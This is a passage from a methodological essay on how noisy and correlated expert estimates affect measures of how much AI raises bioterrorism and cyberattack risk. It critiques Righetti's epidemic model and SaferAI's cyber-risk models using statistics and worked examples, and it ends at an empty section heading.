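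Experts on real panels do share errors. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) analysed 40 panels whose 698 experts had made more than 10,000 forecasts of quantities with known true values. It measured where each true value fell within each expert's range of uncertainty, and these positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. If errors in ln R were equally correlated, even an infinitely large panel would be no better than about 2.6 independent experts, so it still could not detect an R of 1.2.

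Larger panels did not have smaller average errors either. A few forecasts dominated the averages because they were wrong by enormous factors, one by about a hundred million. In a related set of 49 panels, averaging the experts' best guesses gave a mean error of 1,472 times the true value. Combining their whole probability distributions and taking the median reduced this to 3.8 times. Giving more weight to experts who had done well on test questions reduced it to 2.2. Cooke advises looking for better experts rather than enlarging the panel.

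### Difference scores in psychology

Psychologists have long subtracted one test score from another, for instance to measure how much a pupil has learned, and have long complained that the results are unreliable. *Reliability* here means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from error. For two tests with equal variances, an average reliability of r and a correlation of c with each other, the standard formula is

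reliability of the difference = (r − c) / (1 − c)

If two tests each have a reliability of 0.8 and their scores have a correlation of 0.7, the difference between the scores has a reliability of only 0.33. The closer the correlation is to the reliability, the less real variation is left after subtraction.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, measured the reliability of test scores by giving students the same tasks twice, three weeks apart. In one task, participants press a key to show which way an arrow points, and they are slower when the arrows next to it point the other way. The average reaction time had a reliability of 0.74 when the arrows agreed and 0.66 when they conflicted. The difference between these two averages, which psychologists use to measure how easily a person is distracted, had a reliability of 0.40.

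The difference was nevertheless more precise than either of the two times. The standard error of one person's time was 24 milliseconds with agreeing arrows and 32 with conflicting ones. If the errors had been independent, the standard error of the difference would have been √(24² + 32²) = 40 milliseconds, but it was only 15. By the variance formula, the two errors must have had a correlation of about 0.9. This could happen if a person who was tired that day was slow on both kinds of trial. The reliability of the difference was low because people vary much less in how far the arrows distract them than in their overall speed.

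Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, distinguishes *absolute* reliability, which depends only on the size of the error, from *relative* reliability, which compares the error with how much people differ. An effect that is almost the same in everyone has low relative reliability but can be easy to detect in a group's average. If experts all agreed that a model raises the risk by about a fifth, the panel's average could be precise even if nobody could tell from the answers which expert expects the most uplift. But *Clarifying the reliability paradox* argues that, contrary to common belief, poor reliability weakens differences between groups as well as rankings of individuals. A finding that biologists and superforecasters expect similar uplift could therefore mean only that the estimates were too noisy to show a difference.

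### How noisy expert probabilities are

There is surprisingly little evidence on whether people give the same probability when asked again. *An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments across response modes*, which compared percentages, pie diagrams and odds, reported that nobody had yet studied the question comprehensively. In *Improved test-retest reliability criteria as applied to probability assessments*, Curley and Golden (1996) looked for systematic changes between a first and a second round of answers. The general level of the answers was about 2.5 times more likely to change than their spread, and it moved in no consistent direction.

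Such changes in level matter if an expert gives p0 in one session and p1 in another. An expert whose answers are generally a fifth higher in the second session will report an R of 1.2 for a model that adds nothing. If the expert gives both numbers in one session, the change affects both and cancels in the ratio.

Accuracy also varies from one occasion to the next. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had 1,147 people recruited online forecast quantities such as exchange rates. Some questions asked for the probability that the quantity would fall within each of several ranges. Others asked for the value that the quantity had a given chance, such as 75%, of not exceeding. People's accuracy scores in the first and last forecasting surveys had a correlation of 0.26 for the probability questions and 0.58 for the others. The low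 correlation for probability questions suggests that Cooke's "better experts" are hard to identify from a few probability forecasts, although the participants were members of the public, not specialists.

Rounding adds another error. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) examined 888,328 forecasts of political events by 1,832 people. Forecasters could enter any percentage, but 49% of the forecasts were multiples of ten and another 25% were other multiples of five. The researchers then made the forecasts coarser, for example by replacing everything below about 14% with 7%, and recalculated the accuracy. For forecasts near 0% or 100%, this increased the average squared error by 86% among superforecasters but by only 3% among all forecasters. Small distinctions therefore contained useful information mainly when the best forecasters made them.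 The questions looked 76 days ahead on average, and the test did not examine distinctions as fine as 0.30% against 0.36%.

Slight rounding can change D a lot. An expert whose two estimates are 0.30% and 0.36% but who rounds to the nearest tenth of a percentage point will answer 0.3% and 0.4%, which makes D 0.10 points instead of 0.06. If the second estimate were 0.34%, both answers would be 0.3% and D would be zero instead of 0.04.

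It is also unclear how well people grasp the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. In *Human decision making in black swan situations* (Perfors and Van Dam, 2018), 519 Americans chose between two gambles with points they could exchange for money. The riskier gamble offered larger gains but a small chance of losing everything. When the alternative had no such risk, slightly more people chose it than the riskier gamble. When the alternative had a 1 in 10,000 chance of total loss, a fifteenth of the chance in the riskier gamble, most people chose the riskier one. They seemed to notice whether there was a risk but not how large it was.

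For participants who started with few points, the riskier gamble was the better bet, so the first experiment alone doesn't show that they made a mistake. In a second experiment, the chances of total loss were ten times higher and the safer gamble was clearly better, but people choosing between two risky gambles still tended to pick the worse one. Both experiments tested laypeople making choices with a couple of dollars at stake, which is quite different from a specialist estimating the chance of an epidemic.

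In *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001) concluded from experiments about chemical plant accidents that people need fairly rich information about comparable risks before they can judge differences between low probabilities. The format of the answer also matters. After its 2022 tournament on existential risks, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public and found that answers depended heavily on whether people gave percentages or odds. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an institute employee said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but guessed that it was smaller among experts and superforecasters.

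The Forecasting Research Institute (2023) says in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that it is an open question whether skilled forecasters can tell very small probabilities apart. Its example is 0.001% and 0.000001%, which differ by a factor of 1,000. The institute planned to test forecasters in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known, and to have them compare each risk with a familiar one such as being struck by lightning.

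### The argument that a small D is uninformative

A sceptic can combine these results into an argument with four premises:

1. The error in each probability is large compared with D.
2. The two errors are independent.
3. The panel is too small to average the errors out.
4. The decision depends on D.

If all four are true, the panel's estimate of D should have little influence on the decision. Each premise has a serious reply.

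Splitting an attack into steps makes the probabilities easier to estimate. Instead of distinguishing 0.30% from 0.36%, an expert judges whether the AI model raises the chance of completing one step from 10% to 12%, and people have far more experience with probabilities of that size. But many forecasters adjust their estimates in steps of five or ten points. An expert who uses steps of five will either leave the 10% unchanged, which makes the uplift zero, or raise it to 15%, which makes D two and a half times too large. Errors that are large relative to D are therefore hard to avoid when R is 1.2. They are much less likely when R is 5 or more, because rounding matters less and a modest panel can get the sign right.

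The assumption that the two errors are independent is the easiest to challenge. Murray and colleagues use the same group of experts for all the quantities in a risk model, and an expert who overestimates how often criminals attack power grids will probably do so both with and without AI. If the errors in ln p0 and ln p1 had a correlation of 0.9, as in the reaction-time experiment, the chance of a wrong sign at R = 1.2 would fall only from 46% to 39% for a single expert, but the number of experts needed to get the sign right 95% of the time would fall from 320 to 32. A sceptic can reply that the 0.9 comes from timing students' key presses. An expert's error about how much AI helps attackers affects only p1, so no matching error in p0 cancels it.

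Panels are small mainly because qualified people are scarce and the work takes a long time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports using human experts to estimate uplift for only one of its risk models, of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the others, language models simulated the experts. Simulated experts that run on the same language model have learned from the same text and are likely to share its biases. A panel of 320 of them, though easy to produce, may therefore be no more informative than a few independent people, and so may not answer the third premise. Adding human experts would help until their shared biases became the main source of error, and Cooke's results suggest that this happens early.

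The fourth premise is false for some decisions. A regulator who limits total risk needs p1 rather than D, and even one who limits D needs to know only whether D exceeds the limit. Suppose ten experts with independent errors and an error factor of ten produce a combined R of 1.2. The 90% interval for R runs from 0.43 to 3.4, so the panel can't say whether the model raises the risk, but it has good evidence against a tenfold increase. If the baseline of 0.30% is right, the upper end corresponds to a D of about 0.7 points. That would satisfy a regulator who tolerates an extra 1 point, but not one who tolerates only 0.01. Anterola and colleagues similarly compare added harm with a limit when they ask which release conditions would keep it below $1 billion for a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They base their estimate of added harm on the extra attacks AI makes possible and the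 success rate of those attacks, so they don't have to subtract one large total from another.

A noisy difference can also be worth having for someone who makes many similar decisions. The psychometrician Frederic Lord argued that the difference between two test scores may be quite useful even when its reliability is very low, and proposed judging it by how often it leads to correct decisions. If one expert has an error factor of ten and the errors in the two estimates are independent, the expert gets the sign of the difference right 79% of the time when R is 5 and 54% of the time when R is 1.2. Being right 54% of the time could be profitable for an insurer pricing thousands of separate risks, but it would be of almost no use to a company deciding once whether to release a model.

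## When shared assumptions make the errors cancel

The errors in p0 and p1 cannot be independent if the same uncertain number goes into both. In the version of the power-grid example where the AI model improves only the chance of success, both calculations use 20 as the number of criminal groups. If there are really 60, the true p0 is 0.90% and the true p1 is 1.08%, so both estimates were a third of the true values. The ratio R is still 1.2, but D is 0.18 percentage points instead of 0.06.

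The number of groups is a *shared factor*, a quantity that enters both probabilities. If k is the shared factor, and a and b stand for everything else in the two calculations, then

p0 = k × a

p1 = k × b

R = b / a

D = k × (b − a)

An error in k does not affect R. It makes D too large or too small by the same factor as k, but cannot change D's sign.

The cyber estimate by Anterola and colleagues has a shared factor of this kind, because they scale all their dollar figures to a baseline of $500 billion a year. They calculate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year, which makes R, measured in expected harm, about 1.14. At the ends of their 90% interval for the baseline, $100 billion and $1 trillion, the added harm is $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion, and R is still 1.14. All three additions are far above their $1 billion reference,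 so a tenfold uncertainty about the baseline does not affect their conclusion about public access. Their conclusion about access for vetted users only is less secure, because the added harm is below $1 billion at the low and central baselines but so close to it near the top of the interval that they call the result sensitive to their assumptions.

### Righetti's model of epidemic terrorism

Righetti's 2025 model shows how far this cancelling goes in a more complicated case. It covers epidemics that individuals, or groups of up to five people, start on purpose. The model multiplies six quantities:

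1. the number of people with a given education and enough money to try
2. the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who would get past practical obstacles, including the police
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that an attack kills at least 10,000 people, which counts as an epidemic
6. the number of deaths if it does

The first five give the yearly probability of an epidemic, and the sixth turns it into expected deaths. Righetti estimates the first four separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else.

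The with-AI scenario is a hypothetical future system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make an influenza virus. It also helps them write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. An arrow in the table marks each value that changes:

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
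| Could make a virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Only the rise from 1% to 11% follows directly from the trial. Righetti adds the other changes by judgement, reasoning that such a system would probably help biologists too, and that more people might try if they knew they were more likely to succeed.

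With these inputs, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, so R is 7. The 90% credible intervals, from 100,000 Monte Carlo draws, are 0.02% to 1.40% and 0.15% to 12.75%, respectively. In the conclusion, Righetti puts the increase at about 1 percentage point, with a range from 0.1 to 10, and equates it with 14,000 expected deaths a year. But 14,000 is the total with AI, and the baseline is 2,000, so the increase is 12,000.

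A reader can roughly rebuild the sevenfold ratio without knowing how often an attack causes an epidemic, since that chance is the same on both sides. All it takes is each group's baseline chance of an attack and the factor by which AI multiplies it:

| | Yearly chance of an attack, baseline | Multiplier | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.35% | 2 | 0.7% |
| STEM graduates | 0.10% | 11 × 2 = 22 | 2.2% |
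| Everyone else | 0.05% | 10 × 2 = 20 | 1.0% |
| All | 0.50% | 7.8 | 3.9% |

The result is 7.8 rather than 7 partly because the published figures are rounded medians of lopsided distributions, and such medians do not add up exactly. Righetti's total for baseline attacks is 1% a year, twice the sum of the three groups' figures, probably for the same reason.

R is an average of the three multipliers, in which each group counts in proportion to its share of the baseline risk:

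R = 70% × 2 + 20% × 22 + 10% × 20 = 7.8

An error that affects all three groups equally cancels because it doesn't change these shares, but an error about only one group does change them. If biologists were ten times as likely to attack as the table assumes, R would fall to 2.8, and if they were a tenth as likely, it would rise to about 18. R must stay between 2 and 22, the smallest and largest multipliers, however wrong the baseline rates are.

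D can change less than R when the error is in the estimate for a group that AI barely helps. If we assume biologists are a tenth as likely to attack, R more than doubles, but D falls by only 9% because most of the attacks that AI adds come from the other two groups.

Some of Righetti's tables label the 67%, 26% and 26% as the shares of people who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses them as success rates. A reader who took the label literally would use success rates of 33%, 74% and 74%. AI doesn't change the rates in either version, so each group's multiplier is the same in both. But the second version gives biologists much less weight, which makes R about 16.

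Errors in the multipliers do not cancel. If AI made nobody more willing to attack, the multipliers would be 2, 11 and 10, and R would be 4.6. At least one reviewer of the model thought the increase in willingness was too speculative to include, and two others raised the same point.

In a second scenario, AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. Righetti raises the chance that an attack causes an epidemic from 20% to 30%, and the deaths in an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million, so these two quantities no longer cancel. The yearly chance of an epidemic then rises to about nine times the baseline, and expected deaths rise to 26 times. An analyst therefore has to decide for each scenario which factors are shared.

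### What overlapping intervals leave out

It may still be possible to tell whether AI raises the risk, even though the 90% intervals for p0 and p1 overlap between 0.15% and 1.40%. Each interval shows how uncertain one estimate is on its own. By the variance formula, the uncertainty of the comparison also depends on whether the two estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction. Similarly, a map with an unknown scale can show that one road is twice as long as another, even if both could be anywhere from 1 to 100 kilometres long.

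Treating both probabilities as log-normal (meaning that their logarithms follow a normal distribution) gives an idea of how much this matters. The widths of the published intervals imply standard deviations of about 1.29 for ln p0 and 1.35 for ln p1. If the correlation between the two is c, then

standard deviation of ln R = √(1.29² + 1.35² − 2c × 1.29 × 1.35)

The correlations in the table are assumptions, since Righetti does not report one:

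| Assumed correlation | 90% range for R | Chance that R is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 to 150 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 to 62 | 7% |
| 0.7 | 1.3 to 38 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 2.6 to 19 | 0.05% |

The same two intervals can leave R almost unknown or give good evidence of at least a doubling, depending on the correlation between their errors. The 90% range for R excludes 1 once that correlation is above about 0.6.

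An appendix to Righetti's report shows the implied marginal risk only in charts, made by subtracting the baseline from the scenario. The stated range for the increase, 0.1 to 10 points, is only weak evidence of the correlation between the errors. If the errors were independent, D would be negative in about 15% of draws and the lower end of a 90% range would be below zero, so a positive lower end suggests a correlation of at least 0.6. But subtracting the baseline's lower bound from the scenario's, and likewise for the upper bounds, gives 0.13 and 11.35, close to the stated range. This shortcut assumes that the lowest values of p0 always occur with the lowest values of p1, so if it produced the range, the positive lower end is not evidence of a correlation.

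A correlation as high as 0.9 is also open to doubt. Righetti names biologists' willingness to attack as a main source of uncertainty in the results. Both estimates share this factor because AI does not change it, but in the rebuilt table biologists account for 70% of the baseline risk and only 18% of the risk with AI. An error about them therefore moves p0 much more than p1. The correlation would be high only if estimators who are wrong about biologists are usually wrong in the same direction about everyone else.

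### Pairing draws, experts and groups

To benefit from shared factors, an analyst has to compare *paired estimates* (p0 and p1 from the same simulation draw or the same expert) before averaging.

Suppose an attack has a 1% yearly chance of happening without AI and 2% with it, and the chance that it causes an epidemic is either 10% or 40%, with equal probability. In a paired simulation, the computer draws the second number once and uses it for both worlds. Half the draws give 0.1% and 0.2%, and half give 0.4% and 0.8%, so R is always 2. In an unpaired simulation, the computer draws it separately for each world, which produces four equally likely combinations:

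| Draw for p0 | Draw for p1 | p0 | p1 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 8 |
| 40% | 10% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 40% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2 |

AI appears to halve the risk in a quarter of the unpaired draws, although it doubles the risk under either value of the shared assumption. Running more draws only measures the wrong spread more precisely. But the analyst should pair only quantities that are the same with and without AI. If AI makes an epidemic more likely after an attack, but by an unknown amount, the with-AI calculation needs an extra draw for that effect.

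Pairing within an expert means dividing or subtracting each person's own two answers first. This removes from R much of that person's general view of how common terrorists are. Righetti's review of the model made such pairs possible. In March and April 2025, six specialists and five superforecasters estimated the baseline quantities, a task estimated in the instructions to take two to four hours. They then spent about half an hour adjusting their own answers for the AI scenarios. Because each person adjusted their own baseline, the change between their two answers is meaningful.

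This procedure can also make the answers agree too closely. People who start from one number often adjust too little from it, which would make R too low. The reviewers had also read a draft containing Righetti's estimates and reasoning, and after submitting their answers they saw a summary of the group's answers and could revise their own. They were therefore not an independent check on Righetti's estimates, even though they "found similar medians", according to the report's abstract. The model's inputs are not independent of earlier forecasts either, since some of them draw on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 biorisk survey.

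Pairing within a group, the weakest kind, means asking the same panel both questions but summarising the answers to each separately. A bias that every member shares, such as overestimating how many people could afford a laboratory, still cancels in the ratio, but the summaries don't show which two answers came from the same expert.

### Why a difference of medians can mislead

The medians of the six specialists are hard to reconcile with each other:

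| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to make a virus | 75,000 | 350,000 | 4.7 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3 |
| Expected deaths per year | 5,000 | 7,000 | 1.4 |

In Righetti's own results, the last two rows both rise sevenfold because the number of deaths per epidemic stays fixed. The specialists' medians appear to imply that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people without AI (5,000 divided by 0.2%) but only 1.2 million with it.

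There could be a real reason for this. Some reviewers expected trained biologists to cause far more deaths than other attackers. If AI mostly adds untrained attackers, epidemics could become more common but less deadly on average. The median specialist and the median superforecaster thought that the chance of an attack becoming an epidemic depends on who carries it out, while Righetti uses 20% for everyone. This could explain why the specialists' risk estimate only tripled. In the rebuilt table, R falls from 7.8 to 3.9 if a biologist's attack is four times as likely as anyone else's to cause an epidemic.

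But the mismatch could also come from taking medians. Three invented experts give their expected deaths per year:

| | Without AI | With AI | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1,000 | 7,000 | 6,000 | 7 |
| Expert B | 5,000 | 5,500 | 500 | 1.1 |
| Expert C | 6,000 | 30,000 | 24,000 | 5 |
| Median of the column | 5,000 | 7,000 | 6,000 | 5 |

As in the review, the median is 5,000 without AI and 7,000 with it. Subtracting these medians gives an increase of 2,000, although the median expert expects an increase of 6,000. Dividing them gives a 1.4-fold rise, although two of the three experts expect at least a fivefold rise. No expert expects an increase of 2,000, because the 5,000 is B's estimate and the 7,000 is A's.

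Subtracting the medians can also overstate the median increase. If three experts expect rises from 1,000 to 1,500, from 5,000 to 20,000 and from 6,000 to 7,000, the two medians are again 5,000 and 7,000, a difference of 2,000, but the median increase is only 1,000.

Published medians still put some limits on what individuals believe. If every member of a panel expected deaths to at least triple, the panel's median would at least triple too. The ratio of the medians must therefore lie between the smallest and largest individual ratios, and the same holds for differences. So at least one of the six specialists must have expected deaths to rise by about 40% or less, and at least one must have expected the chance of an epidemic to triple or more.

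Medians of small panels are also unstable. In Righetti's combined panel of the five superforecasters and the six specialists, the median chance of an epidemic rises sixfold instead of threefold, from 0.1% to 0.6%, and median expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 8,000.

The same problem affects the headline increase of 12,000 deaths, because the 2,000 and 14,000 are medians across simulation draws, and the difference between two medians is not generally the median difference. Dividing the medians does give the median ratio, whatever the correlation, if the two quantities are log-normal and their logarithms are jointly normal. This is why every range in the correlation table is centred on 7.

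Averages do not have this problem, since the difference between two averages always equals the average difference, whether or not the answers are paired. But averages can be much larger than medians. Under the log-normal approximation, the average chances of an epidemic are about 0.35% and 2.6%, so the average increase is about 2.3 percentage points, compared with a difference of 0.9 points between the medians. An analyst calculating expected losses needs the average increase, but it depends heavily on the highest values in each distribution, which are the hardest to estimate. Publishing each reviewer's two answers side by side would let readers calculate both the median and the average change.

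### When the shared structure is wrong

Pairing removes disagreement about shared factors whether or not they belong in the model. Suppose criminals can enter a company's network through a deceptive email, which works 10% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 30% of the time. AI raises the first figure to 20% and leaves the second alone. An analyst who forgets about software flaws gets an R of exactly 2 and a D of 10 percentage points. With both routes included,

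p0 = 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37%

p1 = 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%

so R is 1.2 and D is 7 points. If the one-route model multiplies both probabilities by an uncertain number of attackers, that uncertainty cancels in every paired draw. The simulation then reports an R of 2 with no uncertainty at all.

Anterola and colleagues warn of a similar mistake in biology. Attackers may have several ways to complete a stage, so a model that treats it as a single step with one small probability understates the chance of success. The effect on R depends on which route AI helps. In the network example, the omission makes R too high. If AI made the missing route easier, R would be too low, and the analyst could conclude that AI adds nothing.

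A model's structure can fix the sign of D in advance. In Righetti's table, every multiplier is at least 2, so AI cannot reduce the risk in any paired draw. Anterola and colleagues set the benefits of AI for defenders to zero, although they acknowledge that it can help defenders find and repair software flaws. They calculate that if defensive AI fully cancelled the extra harm from the two least skilled classes of attacker, about $18 billion of the $67.9 billion would remain. This makes a positive D likely only if we also assume that AI does not help defenders against skilled intruders.

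A quantity can look the same with and without AI only because the analyst has assumed that two changes offset each other. In Righetti's scenario, AI helps attackers plan, yet the share who get past practical obstacles stays at 26% for STEM graduates. This is because the 1% who could make a virus without AI are probably unusually capable, while the extra 10% would be more ordinary and would need the help just to do as well. If the help were stronger than that and raised the share to 39%, the STEM multiplier would be 33 instead of 22, so an analyst who is certain of the 26% baseline could still get the multiplier wrong.

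Splitting a risk into many steps makes such problems harder to see. Murray and colleagues caution that experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different kind of attack, so that the combined result describes no attack that could happen. Righetti warned reviewers that a long chain of steps can also make probabilities too low, because people forget that anyone who has passed the early steps is more likely to pass the later ones. If this lowers p0 and p1 by the same factor, R is unchanged but D is too small. One reviewer objected that success in the laboratory and success at avoiding detection were "too intertwined" to estimate separately.

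An estimate that does not use the chain can expose some of these errors. After filling in the six quantities, Righetti's reviewers saw what the model implied and then gave a final judgement. Several of these judgements differed from the model's answer, but overall they stayed close to it. This is only modest support for the structure, because the reviewers had already seen the model's result. A stricter test would be to ask reviewers for the overall probabilities before they see the model, then compare the R from those answers with the R from the chain.

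## When the two estimates come from different people or methods

An analyst can compare the two estimates expert by expert before averaging only if each expert gave both. In SaferAI's cyber models, the modellers estimated the baseline from their own study of records, while a separate panel estimated the values with AI. If the panel reads a question differently from the modellers, or tends to give narrower ranges, the result shows a change in risk that AI did not cause.

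### SaferAI's nine cyber models

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which SaferAI published in December 2025, covers nine kinds of attack. The table shows whether the computed risk, in expected dollars of damage a year, rose or fell when attackers had the best AI of late 2025:

| Attacker | Attack | Computed risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Email fraud that redirects a company's invoice payments | Higher (the largest rise) |
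| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion, using bought passwords | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| Crime syndicate | Flooding a bank's or retailer's systems with traffic | Higher |
| Crime syndicate | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized business | Higher |
| Crime syndicate | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
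| State-level hackers | Sabotage of a small infrastructure operator | Higher |
| State-level hackers | Sabotage of a large infrastructure operator | Higher |
| The most capable states | Espionage | Lower |

The baseline figures come from government agencies, police, security companies and the press, and mostly date from before attackers widely used AI. The modellers allow for some AI in the baseline, but assume that it could not solve even the easiest test problem in the study. They usually accepted their specialist reviewers' suggested changes. The evidence is thin, because attackers reveal little and victims often keep quiet. In one worked example, the modellers give a most likely value of 50%, and a range from 20% to 90%, for the chance that a ransomware group gets its code to run on a small company's computers. They warn that the source material for this estimate is weak.

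The with-AI values depend on two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had offered rewards for. The estimators gave each factor a value for each of five imaginary AIs, which were defined by the hardest task they could reliably solve. The late-2025 level corresponds to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of Cybench, and to an agent running OpenAI's o3, which scored 12.5% on BountyBench, but today's models are far stronger. SaferAI also assumes that attackers can get past every safeguard and that defenders do not adapt.

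Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached estimated the with-AI values for ransomware against small businesses, each making 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight risk models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered as five invented security professionals, and one real specialist checked the answers for implausible values. SaferAI then divided the mean simulated risk with AI by the mean baseline risk.

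### Why two attacks seemed to become less dangerous

SaferAI has two explanations for the lower computed risk in the espionage and large-company ransomware models, and believes that both applied. One is that the simulated experts expected AI to cause friction, writing that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. They accepted that the most capable state hackers could limit these problems, but small reductions in several factors multiplied into a large reduction in risk. In the espionage model, the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all fell.

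Friction is possible, since a hacker who trusts faulty code may do worse than one who writes it by hand. But skilled attackers can stop using a tool that doesn't help, so AI should lower their success for long only if they misjudge how useful it is. The question may also have encouraged this answer. The prompt that Murray and colleagues published for estimating probabilities includes the instruction to "account for real-world friction", explaining that AI errors make failure more likely. It also lists such errors as a reason for a low minimum estimate. Running the same questions without these lines would show how much of the estimated friction came from the prompt.

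SaferAI's other explanation concerns the ranges. The simulated experts saw the baseline ranges but often gave much narrower and more symmetric ones. This matters because the mean that SaferAI uses for quantities such as the damage per attack, (a + 4m + b)/6, depends on the ends of the range, a and b, as well as on the most likely value, m. An invented example, with damage per attack in millions of dollars, shows the effect:

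| | a | m | b | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.2 | 1.0 | 19.8 | 4.00 |
| With AI, narrower range | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.75 |
| With AI, same shape as the baseline | 0.3 | 1.5 | 29.7 | 6.00 |

In both with-AI rows, the most likely damage is 50% higher than in the baseline. But with the narrower range, the mean falls by 56%, because the calculation no longer includes losses of $19.8 million. If the estimator keeps the shape of the baseline, the mean correctly rises by 50%.

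The mean of a symmetric range equals its most likely value, so an estimator who gave a symmetric range here would have to raise the most likely damage from $1 million to more than $4 million before the model showed any uplift. A narrower range would be justified if the estimator had a reason to think that AI makes very large losses rarer. SaferAI doesn't report such a reason, and describes the narrow ranges as a failure to reproduce the uncertainty in the baseline.

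Human specialists can also give narrower ranges than the modellers. In the test where Murray and colleagues planted false values, they warned the reviewer that some values might be false and replaced the range of 20% to 90% for running code with 60% to 95%. The reviewer objected and suggested 40% to 80%, which is closer to the original but little more than half as wide. Narrowing the range this way hardly changes the mean of a roughly symmetric probability, but similarly narrowing the range of a skewed dollar figure could change its mean a great deal.

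The two negative results are therefore weak evidence that AI made these attacks less dangerous. The positive results may also be too low, because at least one factor fell for the same reasons in the models of data theft, password selling and traffic flooding. Increases in other factors outweighed these decreases.

### How small mismatches multiply

The model of ransomware against small businesses has ten factors. If AI changes nothing but the panel puts each factor 10% higher than the modellers would, the computed risk is about 2.6 times the baseline (1.1¹⁰). If the panel's values are 10% too low instead, the computed risk is about 0.35 times what it should be (0.9¹⁰), so a true doubling of the risk would appear as a 30% fall.

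Mismatches that vary in direction cause less error because they partly offset each other. If each of the ten factors is equally likely to be 10% too high or 10% too low, the total is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.4. The main danger is a consistent habit, such as always giving narrow ranges.

Each step in a model is another place where the two groups can differ. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that the data justified very detailed models and warned that such detail could give a false sense of accuracy.

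### The human panel

One of the nine human experts gave a with-AI value a third of the baseline. SaferAI suggests that the expert ignored the baseline, but the expert may have disagreed with it. Suppose the modellers' baseline is ten criminal groups, while an expert believes there are only two and that AI will raise the number to three. The expert has to answer three, so the modelled effect of AI is a 70% drop in the number of groups. SaferAI did not ask the experts for their own baselines, so we can't tell from the answer alone which explanation is right.

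Another expert gave the same value for one factor at all five levels of AI ability. SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from everyone else's, since they then had reason to be less certain. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. The width of a range therefore depended partly on who gave it, and that width affects the computed mean.

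The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. A step that already works half the time can become at most twice as likely to succeed, but the number of attackers has no such limit.

SaferAI also ran its simulated experts on the small-business model to compare them with the human panel. For probabilities, the simulated estimates differed from the human ones by 6% on average and at most 15%. For quantities, they were up to 70% lower. Such gaps also multiply, so if three quantities are each 54% lower, their product is about a tenth as large. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of total uplift was more than ten times the simulated one.

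A few very high values contributed much of the human panel's average, and more than three quarters of the simulation draws were below it. If an analyst compared human estimates for small businesses with simulated estimates for large companies, the difference might therefore reflect the estimators more than the targets.

### What the error bars leave out

SaferAI's charts show the mean risk with AI as a multiple of the mean baseline risk. The error bars contain the middle half of the with-AI draws, each divided by the same mean baseline. They show the uncertainty in the with-AI estimate, as the captions state, but not the uncertainty in the baseline.

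In the invented damage example with the narrower range, the baseline could be anywhere from $0.2 million to $19.8 million, and many of its draws are far below the mean of $4 million. If a computer draws the baseline and with-AI values independently, the with-AI value is higher in about a quarter of the draws. But the chart would show a bar at 0.44 with error bars from 0.31 to 0.55, so a reader would probably conclude that AI almost certainly reduces the damage.

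However, independent draws may exaggerate the uncertainty. The estimators saw the baseline before answering, so if it was too high, their with-AI values were probably too high as well. Nobody knows how strong this link was, because no estimator gave both numbers. A chart could show the result assuming that errors in the baseline carry over fully to the with-AI estimate, and again assuming that they don't carry over at all.

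SaferAI calls its results illustrative and advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, though it thinks they can help with relative comparisons and judging direction. It published them so that experts could dispute particular values. The two negative results suggest that even the direction needs checking. They also support publishing the numbers, since readers can trace the estimated fall in risk to particular factors and ranges.

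### Language models as panelists

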